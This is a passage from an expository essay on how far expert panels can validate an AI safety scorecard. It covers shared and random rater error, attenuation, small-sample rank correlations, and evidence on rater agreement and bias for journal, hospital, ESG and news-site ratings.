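Having five times as many experts reduces the typical error only from 0.58 to 0.52 of a grade point. No number of experts with the same bias could bring it below 0.50, so three unbiased experts do better than any panel with the bias. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) reaches the same result for correlation between experts, which causes a loss of accuracy that doesn't shrink as the number of experts rises.

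The larger panel can also be more misleading, because the spread of its members' grades reflects only their individual errors, not the error they share. Suppose a company deserves a 2.0 and both biased panels give it an average of 2.5. With the spread assumed here, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.8 to 3.2 for seven experts, which includes the true grade, but from about 2.2 to 2.8 for 35 experts, which excludes it.

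A shared error can change the ranking only if it differs between companies, for instance because experts overrate those that publish the most. If such an error has mean zero and variance b² across companies, this formula is equivalent to the one for the effective number of experts. The correlation between two experts' errors is b²/(b² + s²), here 0.25/0.89, or 0.28. Seven experts then count as 2.6 independent ones, and dividing the total error variance of 0.89 by 2.6 gives 0.34 again.

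### Unreliable ratings and attenuation

Individual errors have a different effect, which is to make agreement look weaker than it is. If the errors in two sets of scores are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they leave the covariance between the scores unchanged on average but increase the variance of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so it shrinks. Psychologists call this attenuation:

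observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other).

Reliability here means the share of a score's variation that reflects real differences. When errors are independent, this share equals the correlation between two parallel measurements. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations in a large population but only approximate for ranks.

*Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology* (Yang and Rouder, 2026) simulates 200 people taking two tests. Their true abilities were drawn from a population with a correlation of 0.7, but their noisy scores correlated at only 0.41. Testing each person more often would have helped, but testing more people would not, because the new scores would have been just as noisy. The equivalent for a scorecard is to have more people with independent errors grade each company.

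Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates the true correlation. In an example from *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments*, an observed correlation of 0.50 between tests with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70 becomes 0.67. A scorecard's maker could fairly use this to argue that a modest correlation with experts partly reflects noise in the experts' rankings. But the correction is unstable when the reliabilities are uncertain. When *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* applied it to simulated data with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation can't exceed 1.

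Averaging experts is a better remedy, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much it helps. If the grades of two individual experts correlate at q, the mean of n experts has a reliability of

nq / (1 + (n − 1)q).

With q = 0.5, the mean of seven experts has a reliability of 0.875 and the mean of 35 has 0.97. If an index had no random error and a true correlation of 0.8 with what the experts judge, it would correlate at 0.57 with one expert, 0.75 with the mean of seven and 0.79 with the mean of 35.

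In 1924 Kate Gordon had 200 people rank ten objects by weight, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recounts. Individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true order, but averaging people's rankings raised this to 0.94. Truman Kelley explained the improvement a year later with the Spearman-Brown formula. Averaging couldn't have raised the correlation this much if most people had misjudged the same objects in the same direction.

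### Why shared errors look like reliability

The Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of the experts' average, equals the effective number of experts multiplied by the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 among 35 experts can therefore be good or bad, depending on its cause. If their grades correlate because they all perceive the same real differences, their average has a reliability of 0.97. If their errors correlate at 0.5, their average is only as accurate as that of 1.9 experts with independent errors. We can't tell from the grades alone which is the case, because a shared error makes two experts agree just as a shared insight does.

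Suppose the companies' true grades have a variance of 0.36, the experts share a company-specific error with a variance of 0.25, and each expert adds an individual error with a variance of 0.64. Two experts' grades then correlate at (0.36 + 0.25)/1.25, or 0.49. Anyone who puts this correlation into the Spearman-Brown formula counts the shared error as real differences between the companies.

| | 7 experts | 35 experts |
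|---|---|---|
| Reliability estimated from the experts' agreement | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Share of variation that reflects real differences | 0.51 | 0.57 |

A second panel of seven experts who relied on the same sources as the original panel, and so shared the same error, would produce grades that correlate at 0.87 with the original grades. For an equally accurate panel whose members shared an error from unrelated sources, the correlation would be only 0.51. The higher correlation reflects the error the panels have in common, not greater accuracy. An index that draws on the experts' own sources gains agreement with them in the same way.

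Common consistency statistics don't solve this. Researchers often report coefficient alpha, which estimates a panel's reliability from how far its members agree. Alpha can be too high when errors are correlated. Although researchers often describe it as a cautious estimate, the theorem that it can't exceed the true reliability assumes uncorrelated errors, as *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* sets out.

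Unanimity is weaker evidence too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions. In simulations with a correlation of 0.2 in the variable that determines whether each adviser is right, this happened about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5 about once in 66. The verdicts gave no sign that anything was amiss. Kohli observed the same effect in real verdicts: when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, where independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. (A few of those errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.)

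Whether combining indicators makes a ranking more reliable can also depend on how strongly they correlate. Austin, Ceyisakar and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking hospital performance based on individual indicators*, studied "rankability", the share of the differences between hospitals that isn't due to chance. They cite a proposal to count values above 0.7 as high, and earlier studies that found 0.90 for pregnancy rates at fertility clinics but only 0.08 for infections across several types of surgery. They then simulated 100 hospitals and combined three yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, readmission and a long stay, into a single scale of severity. In the main simulations, the combined scale always ranked hospitals more reliably than any of its parts when the parts correlated at 0.5 or more, but never when the correlation was zero or negative.

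These thresholds may not carry over exactly, because a weighted sum of grades isn't a severity scale. But a safety scorecard combines areas as different as model testing and whistleblower protection. If companies that do well in one don't tend to do well in the other, the total may separate companies less reliably than one of its parts would. Strongly correlated parts would make the total look more reliable, but a halo effect among the graders would also produce that correlation.

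### The number of companies

Comparing an index with the experts' average ranking of nine companies yields nine pairs of ranks. Adding experts can make their average ranking more accurate, but it doesn't add pairs. For nine pairs, the exact permutation test gives the smallest Spearman's ρ that is significant at the two-sided 5 per cent level.

| Companies | Smallest significant ρ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
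| 6 | 0.886 |
| 7 | 0.786 |
| 9 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.648 |
| 20 | 0.447 |

With five companies, the correlation between an index and the expert ranking is significant only if the two rankings match perfectly. With seven, one substantial disagreement is enough to make it non-significant. For example, if the two rankings agree on five companies but swap two that are three places apart, the squared rank differences add up to 18 and ρ is 0.68, below the significance threshold of 0.786.

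Correlating the index with each expert separately doesn't make up for having only nine companies. Thirty-five experts would provide 35 coefficients, but all of them would involve the same nine companies and the same index. If the index matched the experts' common opinion by luck, it would also match most of their individual rankings. Repeating the comparison every year has a similar weakness. Companies' practices and reputations change slowly, so nine companies over three years are not 27 separate cases.

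Even a significant coefficient is imprecise. The usual approximate interval comes from a transformation that Ronald Fisher devised:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3).

Fisher's method converts ρ = 0.8 to z = 1.10, with a standard error of 1/√6, or 0.41, for nine companies. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.30 and 1.90, which convert back to a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.96. The data are compatible with anything from weak agreement to almost identical rankings. With seven companies the interval would run from 0.12 to 0.97, and with 35 from 0.64 to 0.89. Fisher's method is for ordinary correlations, so intervals for rank correlations should be a little wider.

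Small comparisons also miss real agreement. By the same approximation, if the true correlation were 0.5, a study of nine companies would reach the 0.700 threshold only about one time in five. A study would need about 30 companies to detect that correlation four times in five. A non-significant result from a few companies is therefore poor evidence that a scorecard and the experts disagree.

People usually cite agreement with experts as a reason to trust the index on other occasions, such as next year's edition or a new developer. For that purpose nine cases are few, and the coefficient needs an interval. It needs none if it only describes how two published rankings compare this year, because a scorecard covering all the leading developers hasn't drawn a sample.

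A coefficient can also be high just because two rankings agree on which companies belong at the top. Suppose an index and a panel both place the same three companies above the other six, perhaps because those three are the best known, but their orders within each group are unrelated. The average ρ is then 0.675. Across all possible orders within the groups, ρ reaches 0.700, the threshold for significance, 45 per cent of the time. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the rankings are unrelated, but it doesn't show that they agree on anything beyond the top three. Checking for further agreement requires comparing the orders within each group, and no order of three companies can reach significance.

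### Levels and ranks

None of these calculations measures how safe the companies are. An ordinary correlation stays the same when every score is increased by a constant or multiplied by a positive number, which Yang and Rouder list among its strengths. A researcher can correlate heart rate with temperature and get the same result in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Spearman's ρ discards even more information, since it stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores.

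Suppose five companies score 3.6, 3.1, 2.7, 2.4 and 2.2 points on a scorecard, which is roughly an A− down to a C+. A panel of experts scores each company two grades lower, at 1.6, 1.1, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The experts consider the best company poor and the worst close to failing, while all five pass comfortably on the scorecard. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is still 1.00, because both put the companies in the same order.

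Comparing the two averages would reveal this disagreement, because they differ by two points. The average absolute difference between each company's two grades would also reveal it, and would detect disagreements that cancel out in the averages. Scorecard makers could easily report either figure beside ρ, provided the experts graded the companies on the scorecard's scale and didn't just rank them. But if the experts and the scorecard were each half a grade too generous, both figures would be zero.

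## How far raters agree on journals, hospitals, companies and news

Researchers have compared raters in several fields where, as with AI safety, nobody has a list of correct scores. Most of the correlations lie between 0.3 and 0.9, and the mean of 0.57 that Ye and Skiena reported for MediaRank is fairly typical. Scores may correlate highly because the raters judged one well-defined quality, or merely because they used the same data. Low correlations can result from raters judging different qualities or from a lot of random error in their scores. Some of the studies give enough detail to test these explanations.

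### Journal rankings and surveys of researchers

Bradshaw and Brook (2016), in *How to Rank Journals*, validated a composite index much as the MediaRank study did. They took 25 journals where an ecologist might submit a good paper and averaged each journal's ranks on five citation measures. One of these was the Impact Factor, the average number of citations in a given year to the articles a journal published in the previous two. They then asked ecologists to sort the same journals into five classes, from "elite" to "other", by instinct, without consulting metrics. The Spearman's correlation between the 188 respondents' ranking and the composite was between 0.68 and 0.84, with a median of 0.77.

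That range allows for uncertainty about each journal's position but not for the choice of journals. If we treat the 25 journals as a sample from a larger group, Fisher's approximation gives a wider interval, from 0.54 to 0.89. Asking more ecologists would hardly have narrowed this interval. When Bradshaw and Brook kept only the 58 respondents who had published the most, the median correlation fell only from 0.77 to 0.76.

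Bradshaw and Brook acknowledge that the ecologists were reporting reputation. A journal's reputation probably depends partly on its citation scores. Bradshaw and Brook describe the Impact Factor as "entrenched in the psyche of researchers", so respondents who didn't look it up may well have remembered it. The five measures also overlap heavily. Bradshaw and Brook chose them to be as different as possible, yet a single underlying dimension accounted for 95.3 per cent of the variation among the 25 journals. *Nature* and *Science*, which were far ahead of the rest, probably inflate that figure. But all five measures count citations, so combining them can't correct for anything that citations miss.

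Agreement was lower in a larger survey. Serenko and Dohan (2011), in *Comparing the expert survey and citation impact journal ranking methods*, had 873 AI researchers score 182 AI journals from 0 to 6 for their contribution to the field. The average scores correlated at 0.62 with a measure of citations from Google Scholar and at 0.51 with the Impact Factor. Serenko and Dohan also sorted the journals into five tiers, once by survey score and once by citations. Only 87 of the 182 journals (48 per cent) landed in the same tier both times, compared with about 33 per cent expected by chance.

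Serenko and Dohan also compared an Australian government list that experts had helped to draw up. It correlated at 0.65 with the Google Scholar measure but at only 0.36 with the survey of researchers. The list and the survey both relied on experts, yet they agreed with each other much less than either did with citations. One likely reason the list agreed more with citations is that its experts had used citation measures as part of their evidence.

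The survey also shows that agreement clearly depends on the experts' training. Still, every group of respondents agreed with every other to some extent, so Serenko and Dohan go too far when they conclude that the scores merely reflect respondents' current research interests. The average scores of 365 Europeans and 56 people from the Middle East and Africa correlated at 0.81, while those of 475 people with doctorates in computer science or AI and 57 with doctorates in mathematics, statistics or logic correlated at 0.73. The group sizes in the two comparisons are similar, so random error is unlikely to explain the difference. Between engineers and mathematicians, the correlation was only 0.57. A survey of computer scientists alone would have shown more agreement, but its results would have been no more accurate.

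Familiarity may have affected the scores too. Journals that published more articles tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.39. Serenko and Dohan think the survey method favours large journals, though the correlation could also mean that good journals attract more papers.

### Raters who use the same data

National journal lists offer a rough test of how shared data affects agreement. In *Journal Quality Factors from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kousha (2024) compared the Finnish, Norwegian and Polish lists with two measures for 1,300 journals, based on 100 articles from each. Panels of researchers produced the Finnish and Norwegian lists, while the Polish list combines expert judgement with citation data. The two measures were the journal's citation rate and the average quality score that ChatGPT gave the articles from their titles and abstracts alone. The table gives the median correlation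 across 25 fields of research.

| | Finnish list | Norwegian list | Polish list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation rate | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT score | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Citation rates and ChatGPT's scores both agree best with the Polish list. The correlation for citations is 0.10 higher with the Polish list than with the Finnish one, while ChatGPT's is only 0.03 higher. If the Polish list drew on citation data, that would produce this pattern. The Polish list also has six levels of quality, compared with four in Finland and three in Norway. A finer scale could raise both correlations, though it wouldn't obviously favour citations. Thelwall and Kousha suggest instead that the Polish list may give less weight to national considerations. In mathematics, citation rates had no correlation with the national lists, while ChatGPT's scores had a correlation of 0.82, so even if citations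 agree with experts in most fields, they may not in another.

*Relationships between Expert Ratings of Business/Economics Journals and Key Citation Metrics* (Walters, 2024) compares five expert ratings with ten citation metrics for more than 3,300 journals. The two metrics that agree most closely with the ratings both measure citations per article rather than a journal's total, and both give more weight to citations from important journals. Walters infers that experts think in similar terms. The correlations would be useful evidence about the experts' judgement if they had rated the journals without knowing the metrics, but the same correlations would appear if they had looked at the metrics first.

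Shared data can also explain agreement between hospital ratings. *Correlation between hospital rating agencies' data* compared four organisations' ratings of hospitals in Connecticut and found significant correlations for only two of the six pairs. One was between the non-profit Leapfrog Group and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US government's main health insurance programmes. The study attributes this correlation to Leapfrog's use of CMS data. Connecticut has few hospitals, so the four non-significant results are weak evidence of disagreement.

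### Hospital ratings with different aims

In 2015 a team led by John Matthew Austin, a hospital-quality researcher at Johns Hopkins, compared four national hospital ratings from *U.S. News & World Report*, Healthgrades, Leapfrog and *Consumer Reports*. The American Hospital Association reported that 844 hospitals were high performers in at least one rating, but only 10 per cent of these were high performers in a second. No hospital was a high performer in all four. Some were high performers in one rating and low performers in another, according to *Which hospitals are best or worst*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

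The 10 per cent figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because it depends on how many hospitals each organisation selects. Suppose one organisation names 100 hospitals and another names 700. Even if all 100 are among the 700, only 14 per cent of the named hospitals appear on both lists. Healthgrades' list was called America's 100 Best Hospitals. A fairer comparison uses the 83 hospitals that all four organisations rated. The Hospitalist reported that none of these was rated a high performer by all four or a low performer by all four.

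Austin's team attributed most of the disagreement to differences in what the organisations were trying to measure. Leapfrog concentrates on patient safety, while *U.S. News* relies on death rates and on hospitals' reputations among physicians. NEJM Journal Watch noted that *U.S. News* favoured major teaching hospitals and *Consumer Reports* favoured small hospitals. Two contradictory ratings may both be right if, for example, a hospital is excellent at difficult surgery but careless about infections.

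Some disagreements come from mistakes. Hota, Webb and Stein (2016), in *Consumer rankings and health care*, compared the *U.S. News* rankings with CMS figures on safety events and found inaccuracies in the rankings. They could find these because they had the underlying figures, whereas a comparison with another ranking would have shown only that the two differed.

Hota and other researchers at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago later tried to resolve the conflict by combining ratings. *Rush Unveils Quality Composite Rank* explains that they merged ten measures from five rating systems into one score for 70 high-performing hospitals. The score runs from 1, the best, to 10, according to the Advisory Board (2019), a healthcare research company. Choosing only high performers narrowed the range of quality, which made disagreement more likely.

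Averaging is a good remedy for random error, but Hota himself explained that the systems measure "different outcomes, domains and even time periods". An average of different qualities is a new index with its own implicit weights. Rush's index rewards hospitals that do fairly well in every system, which is a defensible preference but not a correction of anyone's errors. (Rush is also a hospital that these organisations rate.)

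In *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights*, Pollock, Ubl and colleagues (2025) tested how much the weights matter within a single rating. CMS combines 45 measures into a score that determines a hospital's rating, from one to five stars. Pollock and colleagues recalculated this score for 2,700 hospitals with 100,000 random sets of weights. Of these hospitals, 47.7 per cent reached the top tenth at least once, but only 9.0 per cent (244) did so in at least half of the simulations.

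Reaching the top tenth in one of 100,000 simulations is a low bar, and the broad order of the hospitals was fairly stable. On average across the simulations, five-star hospitals were at the 89th percentile, three-star hospitals at the 45th and one-star hospitals at about the 10th. The weights mattered more to which of the good hospitals ranked highest. These hospitals had uneven records, and none of the 2,700 was in the top tenth on half or more of the 45 measures.

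The simulation also provides some evidence of random error. Of the 244 hospitals reliably in the top tenth on 2024 data, only 143 were also reliably there on 2023 data. Agreement between the two years was 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the official five-star rating it was 0.57. Not all of this movement is noise, because some hospitals really do improve or decline, and those near a cut-off can cross it after a small change. But if a rating agrees only moderately with its own previous edition, we can't expect it to agree very closely with another organisation's rating.

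### Scope, measurement and weights

Rating agencies score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, such as emissions, labour practices and the independence of the board, and sell the scores to investors. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies, using data from 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies' overall ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Agreement was weakest on governance, where correlations averaged 0.30. A company in the top tenth of one agency's ratings could be below average in another's.

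Credit ratings, in contrast, correlate at about 0.99. Berg and colleagues explain that creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, while good ESG performance depends partly on people's values. They also point out that financial reporting standards have converged over the past century. Credit raters therefore have both a clear definition and comparable accounts to work from, and we can't tell from the correlation alone which matters more.

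Raters can disagree even when an item is clearly defined. Whether one person is both chief executive and chair of the board is a matter of public record, but two agencies' scores on this point correlated at only 0.59. For membership of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for responsible business, the correlation was 0.92, which is high but still lower than it should be for a simple fact.

Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into differences in scope, measurement and weights. Scope differs when agencies cover different topics. Measurement differs when they assess the same topic with different indicators, for instance judging labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of lawsuits. The rest of the disagreement comes from the weights. To separate the three parts, the researchers sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within each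 category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings. A simple weighted sum accounted for 79 to 99 per cent of the variation in the ratings, depending on the agency.

An invented company shows how the division works. The scores are standardised, so 0 is the average for all companies.

| | Agency A: score | Agency A: weight | Agency B: score | Agency B: weight |
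|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Labour practices | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Lobbying | 1.0 | 0.2 | not covered | none |

Agency A's rating is 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.80 and agency B's is 0.08 + 0 = 0.08, a difference of 0.72. Lobbying, which only A covers, accounts for 0.20 of this, and that is the scope part. For the measurement part, we give both agencies the same weight on emissions, here 0.5, and multiply it by the difference between their scores: 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.40. The remaining 0.12 is due to weights, because A gives emissions more weight than B does. So

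difference (0.72) = scope (0.20) + measurement (0.40) + weights (0.12).

Berg and colleagues did this for every company and every pair of agencies, estimating the common weights from both agencies' data. They then calculated each part's share of the disagreement as

share = covariance of the part with the total difference / variance of the total difference.

The shares add up to 100 per cent, though one can be negative if it tends to offset the others. On average, measurement contributed 56 per cent, scope 38 per cent and weights only 6 per cent. Under a different method of calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little.

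These results mean that publishing or negotiating an index's weights has limited value, because most of the disagreement between two agencies would remain even if they adopted identical weights. The hospital simulation is consistent with this, since random weights mostly left the broad order intact.

Raters who use similar data can still disagree about what to measure. MSCI had bought KLD, another of the six agencies, and the two ratings probably used very similar data. Measurement contributed only 17 per cent of the disagreement between them. Scope contributed 81 per cent, largely because MSCI also scored how exposed each company was to a given problem, which no other agency did.

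The ESG ratings also show signs of random error. The agencies' scores for water and energy had average correlations of 0.36 and 0.38, but their scores for the whole environmental dimension correlated at 0.53. Random errors in single categories would partly cancel out when an agency combines the categories, which would raise agreement. Berg and colleagues note that agreement would also rise if agencies were strict in some categories and lenient in others.

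### The rater effect

Some of the measurement disagreement was systematic. Berg and colleagues found that an agency that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in the others. They call this the rater effect, and it is the same as the halo effect that Campbell and Fiske's matrix exposes. To estimate its size, Berg and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in category scores different factors could explain. The company's identity alone explained 22 per cent. Allowing each agency its own general view of each company raised this to 38 per cent. When they also allowed for companies being better in some categories than in others, adding the agencies' general views raised the share explained by 15 percentage points.

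One possible cause is that agencies assign analysts to companies rather than to topics, so one person's opinion of a company affects all of its scores. Another, which came up in the authors' discussions with S&P Global, is that some agencies don't give a company a good score on any question it leaves unanswered in their questionnaire, whatever the company does in practice. A company that skips many questions will get low scores from those agencies across categories.

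This method detects only impressions that differ between agencies. If all six shared an undeserved good opinion of a company, perhaps because it publishes attractive reports, the calculation would attribute the high scores to the company itself.

Averaging the agencies' ratings would remove some of the error. With an average correlation of 0.54, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the mean of six agencies a reliability of 0.88, if they measure the same thing and make independent errors. Berg and colleagues are wary of averaging because the rater effect shows that the errors aren't random. Impressions peculiar to one agency would still partly cancel out.

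Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG ratings contain useful information despite the noise, especially about how ESG performance relates to stock returns. But they oppose standardising the ratings because they think this would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and discourage research into better ones. Standardised ratings would agree more closely, but only because the agencies would all follow the same procedure.

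Disagreement this large can change researchers' conclusions. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026), in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, studied the gap between what 200 large European companies disclosed about the environment and how much they emitted. Using scores from CDP, an organisation that collects companies' climate disclosures, they found that members of flagship stock indices had a markedly wider gap. This effect disappeared when they used environmental ratings from the financial data company LSEG for the same companies. Companies using more renewable energy had a smaller gap under both sets of ratings.

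The authors had chosen their statistical model from 421 candidates using CDP's scores, and that choice may have favoured effects peculiar to those scores. The two sources also measure different things, since CDP scores climate disclosure and LSEG rates environmental performance more broadly. Even so, a reader who saw only the CDP version would have had no reason to doubt the result for index members.

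### News sites and news articles

Outside credit ratings, raters agree most on news. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Spearman correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Because the ratings correlated despite using different criteria, such as trustworthiness, transparency and lack of bias, Lin and colleagues suggest that the raters may be detecting real differences in journalistic standards.

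That is plausible, but the sites also range from Reuters to the conspiracy site Infowars, and almost any sensible method would rank Reuters higher. Raters agreed less on sites between the extremes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the left-wing site Common Dreams got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check, 0.60 from the rating company Ad Fontes Media and 0.03 from a group of professional fact-checkers. An AI safety scorecard covers a handful of large companies with broadly similar practices, so scoring them is more like comparing sites in the middle of this range.

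Lin and colleagues then combined the ratings into a single score for 11,520 sites. One underlying dimension explained 68 per cent of the variation, which again suggests a common construct. But the fact-checkers had rated only 60 of the sites and Ad Fontes Media only 283. Lin and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates, which make up most of the ratings in the combined dataset. The procedure worked reasonably well on simulated data, but they acknowledge that any bias common to all the sources would remain in the combined score.

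Popularity could be such a bias. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) points out that the website's credibility score depends on an outlet's traffic and its country's press freedom, as well as its factual reporting and political bias. An outlet can therefore raise its score by attracting more readers, even if its reporting stays the same. Lin and colleagues recalculated their correlations with more weight on important sites, and the results hardly changed. Obscure sites therefore probably didn't produce the agreement, but the reweighting doesn't remove the influence of popularity on the ratings themselves.

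Language models now agree with the experts on the worst sites as well. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three models correctly identified between 85 and 97 per cent of the sites that NewsGuard rated unreliable. Their errors depended partly on a site's political orientation. The web text used to train these models probably includes other people's opinions of the same sites and perhaps some of the ratings, so the models may be repeating a common verdict.

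Agreement was much lower when commercial raters judged single articles. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) compared three brand-safety companies, which tell advertisers which pages are unsuitable for their advertisements. Two of them, IAS and Oracle, disagreed on 30 per cent of the 329 articles that only they had rated. The study also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. (This is not the coefficient alpha used for a panel's reliability.) Values for pairs of companies ranged from 0.19 to 0.53, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. The six ESG agencies, at 0.55, were also below that threshold.

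Differences in strictness explain only some of this disagreement. IAS labelled articles unsafe most often and Oracle least often, but the study found that the companies also disagreed about which articles were the unsafe ones. Suitability for advertising is vaguer than reliability, and errors can't average out in a yes-or-no verdict on one article the way they can when a rater scores a whole site.

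## Studies of experts who are influenced or have a stake

Expert opinion is a fair test of a score only if the experts formed it independently. They may instead draw on an earlier ranking, favour whatever they know best, or stand to gain from a particular result. Any of these can bias a whole panel in the same direction, and adding experts doesn't reduce an error they all share. The most convincing evidence comes from studies that compare ratings before and after a change, such as the publication of a first ranking or a switch in who pays the rater.

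### The first world university rankings

People estimating something uncertain tend to start from whatever figure they have just seen and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 before they estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The average guess was 25 per cent after a 10 and 45 per cent after a 65.

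Bowman and Bastedo (2010), in *Anchoring effects in world university rankings*, looked for the same effect among academics. The *Times Higher Education Supplement* published its first world ranking in 2004. Each year it asked academics to name up to 30 leading universities in their area, and this reputation survey made up 40 per cent of a university's overall score. Academics who answered in 2005 could have seen the 2004 ranking, while those who answered in 2004 did so before it was published.

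Using data on 197 universities, Bowman and Bastedo predicted reputation in 2005 from reputation and overall ranking in 2004. If two universities had the same reputation in 2004 but one ranked one standard deviation higher overall, that university's reputation in 2005 was 0.35 standard deviations higher. The 2005 ranking had practically no effect on reputation in 2006 (0.01). Bowman and Bastedo had expected the effect to weaken, because a first edition gives raters a new starting point and later editions mostly repeat it.

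Because this wasn't an experiment, there is another possible explanation. The overall ranking also counted citations and staff numbers. If the 2004 survey measured reputation imprecisely, those extra data could have helped to predict the 2005 survey even if no academic had read the ranking. But they didn't help again a year later, so this explanation works only if the 2004 survey was much less precise than the 2005 one.

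The coefficient linking reputation in the survey to the overall ranking of the same year rose from 0.64 in 2004 to about 0.8 in 2005. Some of that link is automatic because reputation is part of the overall score, but its weight was the same in both years. The experts had probably moved towards the ranking, yet the ranking's makers could have cited the rise as growing expert agreement and as evidence that they were right.

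Makers of rankings can also change their formulas to agree better with experts. Bowman and Bastedo report that the California Institute of Technology rose from ninth to first in the 1999 *U.S. News & World Report* ranking after a seemingly small change to the magazine's formula. The change provoked so much criticism that the magazine returned to its earlier methods the following year. If makers drop a formula because its results look wrong to people in the field, later agreement with those people is poor evidence for the formula used instead.

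Anchoring probably doesn't affect all of an expert's opinions equally. The World 100 Reputation Network surveyed more than 800 academics and senior university staff about how they fill in reputation surveys. Respondents chose the best five universities in their field on the basis of active research. After those five, they named the same few famous institutions and looked back at existing rankings. An expert's first few choices may therefore carry more independent information than the rest of the list.

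Market prices can also react to published ratings, though they might seem a more objective criterion than a survey. In *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) studied the first ratings Moody's published, in 1909, before any regulation required investors to consider them. Public information largely explained these ratings, yet bond yields still moved in response. Anyone who later checked the ratings against yields would have been comparing the ratings partly with their own effects.

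### Journal prestige in UK research assessment

Experts can also defer to a reputation that nobody has published as a ranking. In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels of academics periodically grade the research of UK universities from one star to four, and public funding depends on the grades. In *Judging a book by its cover*, Selby and Firth (2020) asked to what extent journal prestige could explain the 2014 grades.

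The REF published only each department's totals and destroyed the grades of individual articles, so Selby and Firth estimated, for each journal, the probability that an article in it had earned four stars and the probability that it had earned at least three. They chose the probabilities that best reproduced the departments' totals. Political scientists use similar methods to infer how different groups voted from the results in each district. Selby and Firth then calculated how many pieces of research would need a different grade for the journal-based totals to match the real ones, and how much funding would be redistributed if it depended on the journals alone.

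| Field | Universities | Research needing a different grade | Funding that would move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 28 | 17.9% | 8.7% |
| Mathematical sciences | 53 | 15.5% | 8.9% |
| Physics | 41 | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| Chemistry | 37 | 8.2% | 5.6% |

Selby and Firth reject the conclusion, which these small percentages might suggest, that the panels read little more than the names of the journals. They fitted the journals' scores to the results afterwards, so the table shows the most that journals could explain. In economics they estimated scores for 29 journals from the totals of only 28 universities, so a fairly close fit was likely however the panel had graded. Good journals may also publish better articles, in which case a panel that ignored journal names would still give articles in those journals higher grades.

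The errors in the fit also followed a pattern, with the strongest universities doing better than expected from their journals and the weakest doing worse. Selby and Firth infer that the panels distinguished between better and worse articles in the same journal. That is the natural reading, but panels that favoured famous universities would have produced the same pattern.

*In which fields do higher impact journals publish higher quality articles* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) uses the provisional grades of 96,031 individual articles from the 2021 assessment, which Selby and Firth did not have. At least two reviewers graded each article independently before a panel confirmed the result. Across 27 broad fields, the correlation between an article's grade and its journal's average citation rate ranged from 0.11 to 0.43. The correlations would have been higher if the panels had mostly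 based grades on how highly cited the journals were.

This evidence doesn't completely rule out that prestige influenced the panels. Citation rates are an imperfect measure of prestige, and a single article's grade on a four-point scale contains random error that largely cancels out in a department's total. Thelwall and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of 19,130 grades from 2014, in which the correlation for economics was 0.67. Prestige may matter more to the economics panel than to most others.

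An index that scored departments only by their journals could have matched the REF closely in all four of Selby and Firth's fields. The match would not have shown whether the panels had judged the articles or the journals. To find out, researchers would need to give some graders the articles without the journals' names.

### Raters who favour what they know

In *What's familiar is excellent*, Serenko and Bontis (2011) analysed a survey in which 233 researchers in knowledge management, a branch of management studies, scored 20 journals from 1 to 7 for their contribution to the field. On average, people who had published in a journal gave it 5.27, while people who had not published in it gave it 2.19. Reviewers and editors gave their journals an average of 5.26, and everyone else gave them 2.36. The correlation between familiarity with a journal and its score averaged 0.87.

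Serenko and Bontis attribute this to mere exposure, the tendency to like things because we have met them before. They rule out self-interest because authors, who benefit from a journal's prestige, rated journals no more generously than reviewers and editors did. That argument is weak, because reviewers and editors also gain standing from a journal.

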